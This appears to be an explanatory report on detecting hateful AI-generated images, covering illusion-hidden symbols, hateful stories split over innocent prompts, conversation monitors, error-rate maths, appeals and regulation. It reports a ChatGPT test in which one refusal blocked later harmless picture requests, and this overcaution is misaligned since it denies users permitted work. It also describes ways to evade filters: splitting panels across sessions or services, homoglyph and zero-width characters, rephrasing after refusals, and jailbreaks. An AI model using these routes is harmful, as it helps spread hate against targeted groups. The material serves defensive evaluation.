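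The harmless pictures were even easier. Most showed everyday, positive or neutral scenes that a language model had invented, like those a provider might see in requests for children's books. The team doesn't report testing satire, history lessons or posters against racism, which can contain the same objects and caricatures as a hateful picture. Three false positives in 3,650 is therefore encouraging for ordinary animal pictures, but a provider needs a separate test for these more difficult cases.

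### Messages hidden in optical illusions

A detector can also fail because it doesn't pick out the hateful part of a picture. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,571 pictures of ordinary scenes that hid a slur or a hate symbol. People could see the message immediately in 1,031 of them. In the rest, they could see it only from a distance, in a blurred or smaller copy, or with a hint.

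The six moderation classifiers, of which Q16 did best, caught at most 24.5% of the illusions that hid symbols and 20.9% of those that hid slurs. The nine vision-language models caught at most 10.2%, even when told to look for hidden patterns. GPT-4o recognized every slur and symbol shown openly but caught only about 3% of the illusions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current ones would perform.

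Blurring the picture and then increasing its contrast raised GPT-4o's recall from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The blur suppresses the details of the scene, so the larger shape stands out. But Qu and colleagues tested this only on hateful pictures, so they couldn't measure false positives.

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) added harmless illusions that hid digits. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless pictures that pass. Applying one fixed filter, such as a blur, to every picture gave at most about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The filters made hidden shapes easier to see but caused many false alarms.

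Their own method makes seven versions of each picture, for instance with more contrast, clearer edges or less detail. It compares each one with the matching version of reference pictures that show known slurs, symbols and digits. A small network weights each version, because a blurred copy may reveal a faint word while a symbol may be clearer when foreground and background are separated. Another network then classifies the picture as hateful or not.

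This method reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, with a recall of 95.9%. It also flagged 9.4% of the harmless digit illusions. The test did not include ordinary pictures, so a provider would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic before letting the method block anything. Chen and Soydaner found that performance drops on families of symbols absent from training, and they recommend human oversight. A provider can add a new symbol to the reference pictures without retraining the whole system, but only after someone has noticed it.

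## Checking a conversation as a whole

A service can check every prompt and picture in a conversation, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still help a user make a hateful comic, because the insult can lie in the connection between the pictures. To find it, the service has to judge the conversation's prompts or pictures together.

Propagandists used this technique long before image generators existed. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two drawings from a Nazi picture book that Elvira Bauer published in 1936. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Either drawing could pass as an ordinary scene, but together they make the antisemitic claim that the lawyer got rich by cheating his clients.

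A series like this needs characters who look the same in every picture. Some current generators make this easy by using the earlier prompts and pictures in a conversation to draw the next picture. This feature is as useful for propaganda as it is for children's books and comics.

### The experiment with 55 stories

Leng and colleagues started with 4,151 posts from 4chan's politics board from the second half of March 2026. Two annotators independently looked for posts that told a story in at least two parts and lost their meaning if one part was missing. They agreed on 217 posts, then agreed that 64 of these were harmful to a group. The team left out nine that involved the sexual exploitation of minors. Of the remaining 55 stories, 22 targeted Black people, 12 East Asians and nine Jews. Five were dark distortions of children's stories.

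The researchers turned each story into two to five prompts that each described an ordinary-looking scene. They wrote every story in English and Chinese and in three styles: photorealistic, Tintin comic, and Tom and Jerry cartoon. They ran each of the 330 versions three times on each of five generators, for a total of 4,950 attempts. If a generator refused a prompt, they resent it once, unchanged.

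Two annotators then judged whether each complete set of pictures conveyed hate, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 95.2% of the sets. Like the annotators in the study by Chu and colleagues, they knew what to look for.

| Generator | Complete stories out of 990 attempts | Hateful share, English | Hateful share, Chinese | Hateful share, both languages | Hateful stories as a share of all attempts |
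|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 968 | 96.9% | 64.3% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 935 | 97.0% | 98.7% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 945 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 940 | 99.0% | 66.1% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT Image 2 | 929 | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 92.9% |

More than 80% of the complete stories from each generator were hateful, and GPT Image 2 had the highest share at 99.0%. It also failed to complete a story slightly more often than the others, so Gemini 3.1 Image produced the most hateful stories per attempt. The failures include technical errors as well as refusals. The team reached all five generators through their APIs, so the results don't show how the companies' own apps would respond.

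### Do better generators widen the gap?

Leng and colleagues argue that a generator that follows instructions more closely can also depict a hateful story more reliably, and that safety doesn't improve automatically with capability. Their best evidence is the Chinese results. Some stories depended on text in a sign or speech bubble, which the two older generators often garbled. Annotators labeled those sets safe because the message was unreadable. The newer generators rendered the Chinese text correctly, and their hateful share rose to about 99%.

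The English results don't show the same trend. All five generators scored between 96.9% and 99.0%, which left almost no room for the newer ones to do worse. The data support the narrower claim that better lettering removed an accidental obstacle. A provider that sees a low rate of hateful pictures in one language should therefore check whether its generator can write that language before crediting the safeguards.

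### What existing detectors miss

To test detectors, the team used 969 hateful sets from the three newer generators and 990 harmless ones. Each harmless story closely copied a hateful one, with the same setting and many of the same characters but without the hostility, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing which group appeared. Because some detectors accept only one picture at a time, the researchers also joined the panels of each story into one tall picture.

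| Detector | Recall, joined panels | False-positive rate, joined panels | Recall, separate panels | False-positive rate, separate panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.5% | 1.1% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| Q16 | 34.9% | 8.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Not tested | Not tested | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 1.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
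| Llama Guard 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The detectors built for safety checks did worst, with a recall of at most 34.9%. The best general vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached 67.5%. Every detector in the table received the whole story, so showing a detector all the panels isn't enough by itself.

### Reading all the prompts so far

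Leng and colleagues also built a monitor that checks prompts before the generator draws each picture. Each time the user sends a prompt, a language model reads all the prompts in the session so far, in order. If the model finds hateful intent, the service blocks the request and ends the session.

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a bakery with a full shelf of cakes and a football fan in a red scarf at the counter. The next prompt asks for the same shop with an empty shelf and the fan leaving with a bulging bag. On its own, the second prompt describes a customer going home, but after the first it suggests a theft. The judge still has to decide whether the fan is one thief in a crime story or represents all fans of that team.

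The team used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. They also tested an image generator as the judge on 100 finished sets, but it was right only 68.0% of the time, partly because it often drew or edited a picture instead of answering.

The monitor stopped 107 of 110 hateful prompt sequences, a recall of 97.3%, and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.82%. The test was small because the monitor reads only text, so the three picture styles added no cases beyond the 55 stories in two languages. With so few harmless sequences, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 6.4%.

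Longer conversations could also produce more false alarms, because the monitor makes a new decision at every prompt. If each decision has a 0.6% chance of being a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1.8% in a conversation of three prompts and about 17% in one of 30. The real increase would probably be smaller, because successive decisions rely on much of the same text. The stories in the test had at most five prompts, so a provider would need to measure the false alarm rate on its own longer conversations.

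Leng and colleagues don't report how well the same judge does when it reads only the latest prompt. Some of the stories end with a spoken line that a careful judge might question even without the earlier prompts, so part of the 97.3% may come from using a capable language model rather than from keeping the history. A provider can measure the difference by running its judge both ways on the same conversations. It should also record at which prompt the judge stops a story, because a user who is stopped at the last panel already has the others.

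In a second version of the test, the user uploads the first picture and continues with prompts, and the monitor checks the picture and prompts together. The monitor caught 92.6% of the 969 hateful stories and flagged none of the 990 harmless ones.

### When an old refusal blocks new requests

A conversation check can go wrong if it records that a refusal happened but not what the refusal was about. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) documents what looks like this error in ChatGPT. In 30 conversations in November 2025, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph and asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark. ChatGPT refused, and DeVilling then asked for four harmless pictures, including an abstract pattern and a cup of coffee.

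ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In ten conversations without the upload and the first request, it refused none of the 40 requests. In the blocked conversations, it still wrote a short computer program when asked, so the block affected only pictures. The refusals continued for as long as DeVilling kept testing, up to nine minutes.

The experiment can't show what happened inside the service. The comparison conversations had no uploaded photograph, so the photograph's continued presence might have caused the refusals. The trigger was also copyright rather than hate, and OpenAI has since replaced the image system. The result is still a useful warning, because the only remedy DeVilling observed was starting a new conversation. That works just as well for someone with bad intentions, so this kind of block mostly inconveniences people who don't know to start over.

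The monitor in Leng and colleagues' study also ends the session after it raises a flag. A provider could instead block only the current request and make a new judgment on the next one, using the full conversation history. A request for a picture of a cup of coffee would then pass unless the coffee was part of the story.

### Checking the finished set

A social media platform that receives a comic usually has no access to the prompts, so it has to judge the pictures. Leng and colleagues improved on the existing detectors by having Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describe the whole story and then judge the description. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets.

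| Check | What it examines | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt monitor | All prompts so far | 97.3% | 1.82% |
| Prompt monitor with an uploaded picture | The first picture and all prompts so far | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Description, then verdict | Finished panels, joined | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Description, then verdict | Finished panels, separate | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Finished panels, separate | 78.9% | 5.9% |

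The fairest comparison is between 92.6% and 80.2%, because both come from the 969 hateful sets, while the 97.3% comes from a different and much smaller test. Reading the prompts helped, probably because a prompt can state who a character is or what has changed, which a viewer would have to infer from a picture.

The fine-tuned model's training data included other pictures of some of the stories it was tested on. On the 25 stories that were not in the training data, its recall was 76.7% and its false-positive rate was 7.1%. The small drop in recall suggests that it learned more than the particular stories, although all 55 stories came from the same message board.

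Leng and colleagues recommend monitoring the prompts and checking the finished set as well. They didn't measure how many stories would escape both.

### Repeated attempts after a refusal

A user whose prompt is refused may change a word and try again until a version passes. A single refusal is weak evidence of this, but twenty near-identical prompts in ten minutes suggest it. A provider can detect such a series by cleaning each new prompt and measuring its cosine similarity to recently refused prompts from the same account. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) classifies user sessions on language-model services partly by how refusals accumulate and partly by the timing of requests, which programs send at more regular intervals than people do.

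Counting refusals can also make an unfair filter more unfair. In Kim and colleagues' study, the classifier NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts almost three times as often in Chicano English as in standard American English. Suppose a service uses that classifier and restricts any account with three or more refusals in ten prompts. At the measured rates, and if the errors were independent, about 20% of harmless users who write standard English would reach the limit within ten prompts, compared with about 89% of those who write Chicano English.

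Looking at what changes between attempts is safer. A teacher whose request for a history panel fails might remove a symbol or explain the lesson. Someone determined to get a forbidden picture is more likely to keep the scene and disguise the words. A language model can check which pattern the whole series resembles, but no published test shows how accurately it would do this for hateful pictures.

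### Stories split over sessions, accounts and services

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time misses a hateful story whose panels were made in separate conversations. *Magnet* (2026) found the same weakness in checks on text models, where users could build up harmful results across sessions that each looked harmless. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) grouped similar requests from different accounts and detected misuse up to 31% sooner in a test on cyberattacks, though the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

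A user who continues a picture story in a new conversation will often upload an earlier panel to keep the characters looking the same. This helps the defender, because the monitor can check that panel together with the new prompts, as in the test with an uploaded first picture. If the user describes the characters again instead, the provider has to compare prompts across the account's conversations.

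When a user splits a series of pictures between two companies' generators, neither company sees all the prompts. Only someone who sees the finished series, such as the platform where it appears, can judge it as a whole.

When requests come through an app, one account may carry the prompts of thousands of people. A provider that joined them into one history could mistake unrelated prompts for parts of a single hateful request. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a report on potentially abusive users. Like OpenAI's safety identifier, the report depends on the app's operator to tell users apart.

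### What providers say they monitor

OpenAI counts single pictures in its published hate results for Images 2.5, and the system card reports no test of a series. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, acknowledges that a message can seem harmless alone but be part of a worrying pattern within or across conversations. OpenAI's reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, and a ban can extend to the user's other accounts.

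Microsoft scores patterns of use in its Azure OpenAI service. The score rises with the frequency and severity of harmful content and with repeated attempts that suggest intent. AI models review flagged material by default, and employees review it when the automated result falls short of the required confidence level. Customers usually get a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends them.

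Google's *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini API list hate speech among the violations that automated systems look for. If a project is consistently suspicious, Google employees may review it.

These descriptions show that large providers look beyond single requests. The descriptions give no recall or false-positive rate for that monitoring, so outsiders can't tell whether it would catch a hateful story told through ordinary pictures. If the pattern score depends on earlier flags, as Microsoft's description suggests, such a story might never raise the score.

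### The privacy cost of keeping histories

Monitoring a single conversation requires little extra storage, because a service that keeps characters consistent across pictures already needs the earlier prompts and pictures. Monitoring an account requires keeping them for longer. Prompts can reveal a user's religion, health or politics, and a search for hate singles out prompts that mention religion and ethnicity.

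Google keeps prompts and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days to monitor for abuse. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, including logs of picture generation and editing. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which generally keeps their content out of these logs. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks for such customers judged each interaction separately. These checks would therefore miss a story whose panels came from separate requests.

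OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare related interactions and staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. In one version, the content stays in storage the customer controls. In another, OpenAI stores it encrypted, but its documentation lists the API's dedicated image functions as ineligible for that version. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

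Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all customers of the company's most capable language models to accept 30 days of data storage. One reason is that some attacks send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, a pattern that is visible only when the prompts are viewed together. Anthropic limits who can read the stored text and records every access in a log that reviewers can't alter.

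Microsoft lets some customers opt out of storage and human review, and warns that detection may then be less accurate. It doesn't say by how much, so a customer can't weigh the loss of safety against the gain in privacy.

A provider could store embeddings instead of prompts and still find near-identical requests. But Park and colleagues turned embeddings back into words, so this protects users less than it seems to. Deleting the prompts also removes the evidence a wrongly suspended user would need for an appeal.

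*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risks in chatbot conversations, recommends encrypting detection results, restricting access to them and keeping them only as long as monitoring requires. It also warns against using its detections to judge particular users. A provider has to judge particular users when it suspends accounts, so it needs stronger evidence than a score, and usually someone has to read the conversation to get it.

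## Testing the defences, setting thresholds and acting on a flag

A flag is a reason to suspect that a prompt or picture is hateful. Whether it justifies refusing a request or suspending an account depends on how often the detector is wrong and how rare hateful requests are. A provider can measure the detector's errors with a test set, but it has to use its own traffic to estimate how common hateful requests are.

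### A test set for auditors

An auditor can organize the test set by scene and write four versions of each. The example below uses football fans, but a real test set needs scenes about the groups the provider's policy protects.

| Version | Example | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning scene, ordinary spelling | Red fans as donkeys in a muddy field while blue fans laugh at them | Whether the detector recognizes the insult |
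| Demeaning scene, altered spelling | The same words with a Cyrillic а in "fans" | How much recall the alteration costs |
| Harmless twin, ordinary spelling | Red fans and blue fans feeding donkeys in a muddy field | Whether the detector reacts to the subject alone |
| Harmless twin, altered spelling | The same words with a Cyrillic а in "fans" | Whether the detector mistakes the alteration itself for hate |

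The harmless twin should differ from the demeaning scene as little as possible. For one of their stories, Leng and colleagues kept the forest and the children but replaced an armed hunter with a friendly park ranger and rewrote the last line. A detector that flags both versions is reacting to the setting or the children rather than the hostility.

It is easy to leave altered harmless texts out of a test, which can make the results badly misleading. Shill and Nandi showed this by inserting invisible zero-width characters into the texts they gave to detectors of AI-written text. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written text higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they altered only the AI-written texts, one detector's AUROC seemed to rise from 0.752 to 0.996. When they altered both kinds, it fell to 0.576, because the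 detector had mostly been reacting to the inserted characters.

If every altered prompt in a hate filter's test is hateful, the filter could do well on the test and then block people who had pasted an invisible character from a document. A stronger model doesn't necessarily prevent this. When Shill and Nandi gave one detector a better language model, its results on unaltered texts improved, but it flagged 99.9% of the altered human-written texts, up from 2%. The test prompts should also be as short as real ones, because another detector flagged 61% of 50-word human-written texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

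Because filters can treat dialects differently, each scene should be written in several scripts and dialects by people who use them. The test should also include legitimate foreign text, such as "Москва" in a request for a postcard, so that a filter that blocks every Cyrillic letter does not get a perfect score.

When dividing the data, the developer must keep all versions of a scene in the same group. Suppose each scene has 12 versions and the developer puts a random 80% of the prompts into the training data. The chance that none of a scene's 12 versions ends up there is 0.2¹², about four in a billion. The detector would therefore have trained on versions of almost every scene in its test. Chu and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole scenes to either training or testing. A provider should set aside a third group of scenes for choosing the threshold, because a threshold tends to perform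 better on the data used to choose it.

The auditor should report recall and false-positive rates for each targeted group, dialect, script and kind of alteration. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts in standard English and 20% in a dialect that makes up 2% of the test, its overall rate is only 1.4%, which on its own gives no reason to suspect a problem.

### Why most flags can be wrong

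The table uses an invented figure of one hateful session in a thousand. It applies the rates for two checks to a million items each. Leng and colleagues tested the first, a conversation monitor, and Chu and colleagues tested the second, a picture check called depiction reversal.

| | Conversation monitor | Depiction reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1,000,000 sessions | 1,000,000 pictures |
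| Hateful items | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| False-positive rate | 1.82% | 0.082% |
| Hateful items caught | 973 | 927 |
| Harmless items flagged | About 18,180 | About 819 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5.1% | 53.1% |

Only about one in twenty of the monitor's flags is right, because harmless sessions outnumber hateful ones by 999 to one.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. If *h* is the share of items that are hateful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

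precision = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

If one item in a hundred were hateful, precision would be 35% for the monitor and 92% for the picture check. At one in ten thousand, precision would fall to 0.5% and 10%. A provider therefore can't copy a threshold from a service whose users behave differently.

If one session in a thousand is hateful, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, or one error in roughly 9,000 harmless sessions, for 90% of its flags to be correct. Its measured false-positive rate is about 170 times that.

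The table doesn't show that checking pictures is better than checking conversations, because the harmless examples in the monitor's test were much harder to tell from hateful ones.

### How uncertain a rate based on three errors is

The 0.082% rests on three errors in 3,650 harmless pictures. A few more or fewer errors could easily have occurred by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its upper limit is the rate *u* at which three or fewer errors would have had only a 2.5% chance:

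Σ C(3650, *k*) *u*ᵏ (1 − *u*)³⁶⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, with *k* running from 0 to 3.

Here C(3650, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures from 3,650. The solution is about 0.24%. A similar calculation for three or more errors gives a lower limit of about 0.017%. Among 999,000 harmless pictures, there could be from 170 to 2,400 false flags, so precision could range from 85% down to 28%.

The calculation treats every picture as a separate test, but Chu and colleagues made 3,200 of the 3,650 pictures from 80 scenes, with 40 pictures of each. If the detector misclassifies one picture of a scene, it may misclassify others of the same scene, so the interval understates the true uncertainty.

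The monitor made two errors in 110 harmless sequences, which leaves an even wider range. The interval for its false-positive rate is 0.2% to 6.4%, so a million sessions could produce between 2,000 and 64,000 false flags. At the recall measured in the test, precision would range from 33% down to 1.5%.

As a rule of thumb, if a monitor flags none of *n* independent harmless items, its true false-flag rate is probably below 3/*n*, though it may not be zero. The version of the monitor that also reads an uploaded picture flagged none of 990 harmless stories, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags in a million harmless sessions.

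An auditor can use the same rule to plan the size of a test. Showing that an error rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless items with no errors. If a test contains only 100 harmless prompts in a dialect, even a perfect result can't rule out a 3% error rate for people who write in it.

### Why the errors of two detectors can't be multiplied

A provider may hope that several imperfect detectors will cover one another's mistakes. If the five detectors that Chu and colleagues compared had failed independently, the share of hateful pictures that all five missed would have been the product of their miss rates:

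0.261 × 0.323 × 0.575 × 0.720 × 0.430 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%.

The actual share was 10.4%, about seven times as high. The detectors also caught the same pictures more often than expected by chance. All five caught the same 18.4% of the pictures, whereas multiplying their recalls gives 3.4%.

This happens because some pictures are harder than others for every detector. Suppose half the pictures are easy and two detectors catch all of them. The other half are hard, and each detector misses half of those. Each misses 25% of all pictures, so multiplying their miss rates gives 6.25% as the share that both miss. Even if their errors on the hard pictures are independent, both miss 12.5% of all pictures.

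False positives can overlap in the same way. Suppose two detectors each flag 1% of 999,000 harmless prompts, and the provider blocks a prompt only when both flag it. If the detectors' errors were independent, the provider would wrongly block about 100 prompts, or 0.01%. If both detectors made exactly the same errors, it would wrongly block nearly 10,000, or 1%.

The correct formula for two detectors, *A* and *B*, is

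P(both wrong) = P(*A* wrong) × P(*B* wrong when *A* is wrong).

The provider therefore has to test a second check on the items that the first one got wrong. Suppose the provider runs a second check on the monitor's 19,155 flagged sessions, and this check keeps 90% of the correct flags. If it clears 95% of the false ones, 876 hateful and about 909 harmless sessions remain, and precision rises from 5% to 49%. If it shares many of the monitor's weaknesses and clears only half the false flags, precision rises to just 9%.

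Using different evidence for the second check may help, for instance judging the finished picture after a conversation monitor has flagged the prompts. Even then, the two checks may still make some of the same mistakes if they use related models. The monitor and depiction reversal, for example, both used models from Google's Gemini family.

### Choosing a threshold

Leng and colleagues recommend choosing a detector's setting according to how costly each kind of error is. One way to do this is to act on a flag only if

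*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*),

where *p* is the chance that the flag is right, *W* is the harm of acting against an innocent user and *M* is the harm of letting a hateful item through.

If the provider considers one released hateful picture five times as bad as one wrongful refusal, it should refuse when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%. On the invented figure of one hateful item in a thousand, only the picture check's flags meet this standard, not the monitor's. If the provider considers a wrongful suspension 20 times as bad as leaving one guilty user active for longer, it would need to be more than 95% sure before suspending an account. Neither kind of flag is enough for that.

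The weights are a policy judgment that tests cannot determine. Writing them down lets an auditor check whether the service follows its own standard. The provider should also measure precision separately for different score ranges, since a flag just above the threshold is usually less reliable than one with a very high score.

Shill and Nandi set the threshold with a simple procedure that works for any detector that gives a score. They took half of the unaltered human-written texts and used the score that only 1% of them exceeded. On the remaining half, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.1% of texts in one collection and 0.9% in the other. The same threshold failed badly on altered texts, so a provider that cleans its prompts should set the threshold on cleaned prompts and test the complete procedure.

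### What to do after a flag

The provider can match its response to the strength of the evidence and to how easily it could undo a mistake. The recommendations below assume hate is about as rare as in the example.

| Evidence | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign letter inside an English word, in a harmless scene | Repair the word and tell the user | The letter is not evidence of hateful intent |
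| A listed word with almost no harmless use | Block the request | Such a list causes few wrongful refusals |
| A flag from the conversation monitor alone | Run a second check before drawing the next picture | Most of these flags are wrong |
| A flag from the picture check alone | Withhold the picture and offer an appeal | About half of these flags are right, and the provider can still release the picture |
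| Disagreement between checks about satire, history or counter-speech | Ask a human reviewer | The decision depends on context |
| Several violations that reviewers have confirmed on one account | Have a person decide about suspension | A wrongful suspension does more harm than one wrongful refusal |

Human review can't replace accurate filters. At two minutes per case, reviewing the monitor's 19,155 flags would take about 640 hours, compared with 58 hours for the picture check's 1,746. At OpenAI's volume of 4 billion pictures a week, the picture check alone would produce about 7 million flags at the same rate. Reviewing them would take 230,000 hours a week, the work of nearly 6,000 full-time employees. A large provider therefore has to reserve reviewers for difficult cases, appeals and decisions about accounts.

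Reviewers should also see a random sample of flags that the service handled automatically. By reviewing 400 of the monitor's flags, a provider could tell whether roughly one in twenty or one in two is correct. Sampling unflagged sessions is much less useful for measuring recall. In the example, only 27 of the 980,845 unflagged sessions are hateful, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. To find out what the monitor misses, the provider needs prompts from its test set, whose correct labels it already knows.

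### When someone else altered the prompt

A user who copied an altered prompt needs to know what the service found, what it changed and whether the event affects the account. A notice could read:

> The word "fans" in your prompt contained a letter from another alphabet. We replaced it with the ordinary letter before drawing your picture. If you copied the prompt, the letter may have come from the source. This notice does not count against your account.

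The notice should show the original and repaired text side by side, with the changed character marked. It should also let the user restore the original character if it belongs there, provided that the original text passes the filters. The notice doesn't accuse the user or state who made the change.

If the provider discovers the alteration after generating the picture, it should offer the user a new picture made from the repaired prompt. It can also ask where the user got the text. If several users name the same database, the provider can contact its operator, warn other people who used the prompt and remove any flags the prompt caused on their accounts.

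When a repaired prompt still asks for something hateful, the provider should refuse the request and name only the broad rule it breaks, such as the one against harassment, without revealing the score, the threshold or the matched word.

When a person uses the image generator through a third-party app, the provider often can't contact them because it has only a hashed identifier. The provider can instead return the notice to the app with the picture and require the app's operator, by contract, to display it. If the app altered the prompt, the operator may have a reason to hide the notice, so the provider should use a test account to check that users can see it.

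### Appeals

The easiest appeal to run is an automatic second review. The user adds a short explanation, and a different model re-evaluates the request using that explanation and the full context. This can quickly correct an obvious mistake, such as blocking a request for a history lesson. The explanation shouldn't decide the case by itself.

If the second look confirms the refusal, the user should be able to request a review by a person who had no part in the original decision. The reviewer needs the raw, cleaned and rewritten prompts, the picture if there is one, and any parts of the conversation needed to interpret them. The record should also show the policy version and threshold that applied at the time, since both may have changed.

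Suspensions need a faster and more thorough process than single refusals. The provider should tell the user which requests led to the decision and give them a chance to respond, before the suspension if the risk allows. It should keep the relevant records until the appeal ends, even if it would normally delete them sooner. When an appeal succeeds, the provider should restore access and remove the mistaken flags from the account's history, since they could otherwise trigger another suspension.

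The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the false-positive rate, because most people change the prompt or leave instead of appealing. If users appealed 2% of the monitor's 18,180 false flags, reviewers would see about 360 cases. People who write the service's main language poorly may be the least likely to appeal, even if the filter affects them more than other users. A provider should therefore offer appeals in the languages its users write and compare the results with its random sample of flags.

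### How providers responded to weaknesses in 2026

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had added safeguards after researchers at the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce sexualized and violent pictures, according to a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not respond to a request for comment about a similar weakness. But Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tested it.

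When a company says it has added safeguards, someone has to repeat the test to find out how well they work. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, retested whether six image generators would make pictures that spread false claims about elections. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company showed real safety improvements.

That company appears to be OpenAI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that the fast version of ChatGPT had earlier been easier to misuse than the slower one. In October, the fast version answered a request for a fake government memo with a cartoon, and the slower one refused. Two other services had become less strict. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused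 to make in April.

These cases concern nudity, violence and elections, so they can't show how the companies would respond to a weakness in their hate filters. But they give a provider a reason to rerun its test set after every update, and to do so in every mode it offers, since a user refused in one mode can switch to another.

In the retest, some generators left out the detail that made a picture deceptive without telling the user, and Ahmed found that another service would put it back. Ahmed concludes that refusing a forbidden request outright may sometimes be better than altering it. A refusal also makes an appeal possible, since users who don't know that a service changed their request have no reason to complain.

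### Legal duties in December 2026

California's AI Transparency Act covers AI-generated pictures whatever they show, including hateful but lawful ones. Companies must include information about origin in the images they generate and offer free public tools for detecting AI-generated media. The law doesn't require them to refuse hateful requests. A label can help trace a picture, but only if someone checks for it. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots do not.

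The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further for very large services, but its strictest rules don't yet apply to ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold for that classification is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

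| Duty | In force in December 2026 | Does it reach hateful but lawful pictures? | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin information and detection tools under California's law | Yes | Yes, but it requires labels, not refusals | The company that generates the picture |
| Extra EU duties for ChatGPT as a very large search engine | No, from January 2027 | Possibly, through the assessment of risks | OpenAI |

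The extra EU duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks. Article 34 of the Act counts discrimination and harm to human dignity among these risks, so the assessment can cover lawful content. This doesn't require a company to block every such picture. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue and that Grok was already under scrutiny under the same law.

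It is less clear whether the duties will cover image generation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. A picture that ChatGPT generates from a prompt without searching may fall outside that function. The Commission will have to settle the question through its supervision.

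In the Act, "online intermediaries" include search engines and social media platforms, not only services that pass prompts to a generator. OpenAI has duties because of how ChatGPT is classified. A small app doesn't take on those duties just by forwarding prompts to OpenAI's generator, but it may have its own if it also hosts or publishes the pictures.

CyberWell argues that national AI rules often treat AI models and social media platforms separately and so overlook how hateful pictures move from one to the other. CyberWell campaigns for stricter rules, but the California and EU examples fit its description. When hateful pictures are lawful, a provider therefore relies mainly on its own usage policy and its contracts with the apps that send it prompts for enforcement. A contract can require an app to keep the original text, identify users consistently and pass on notices, none of which the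 provider can do alone.
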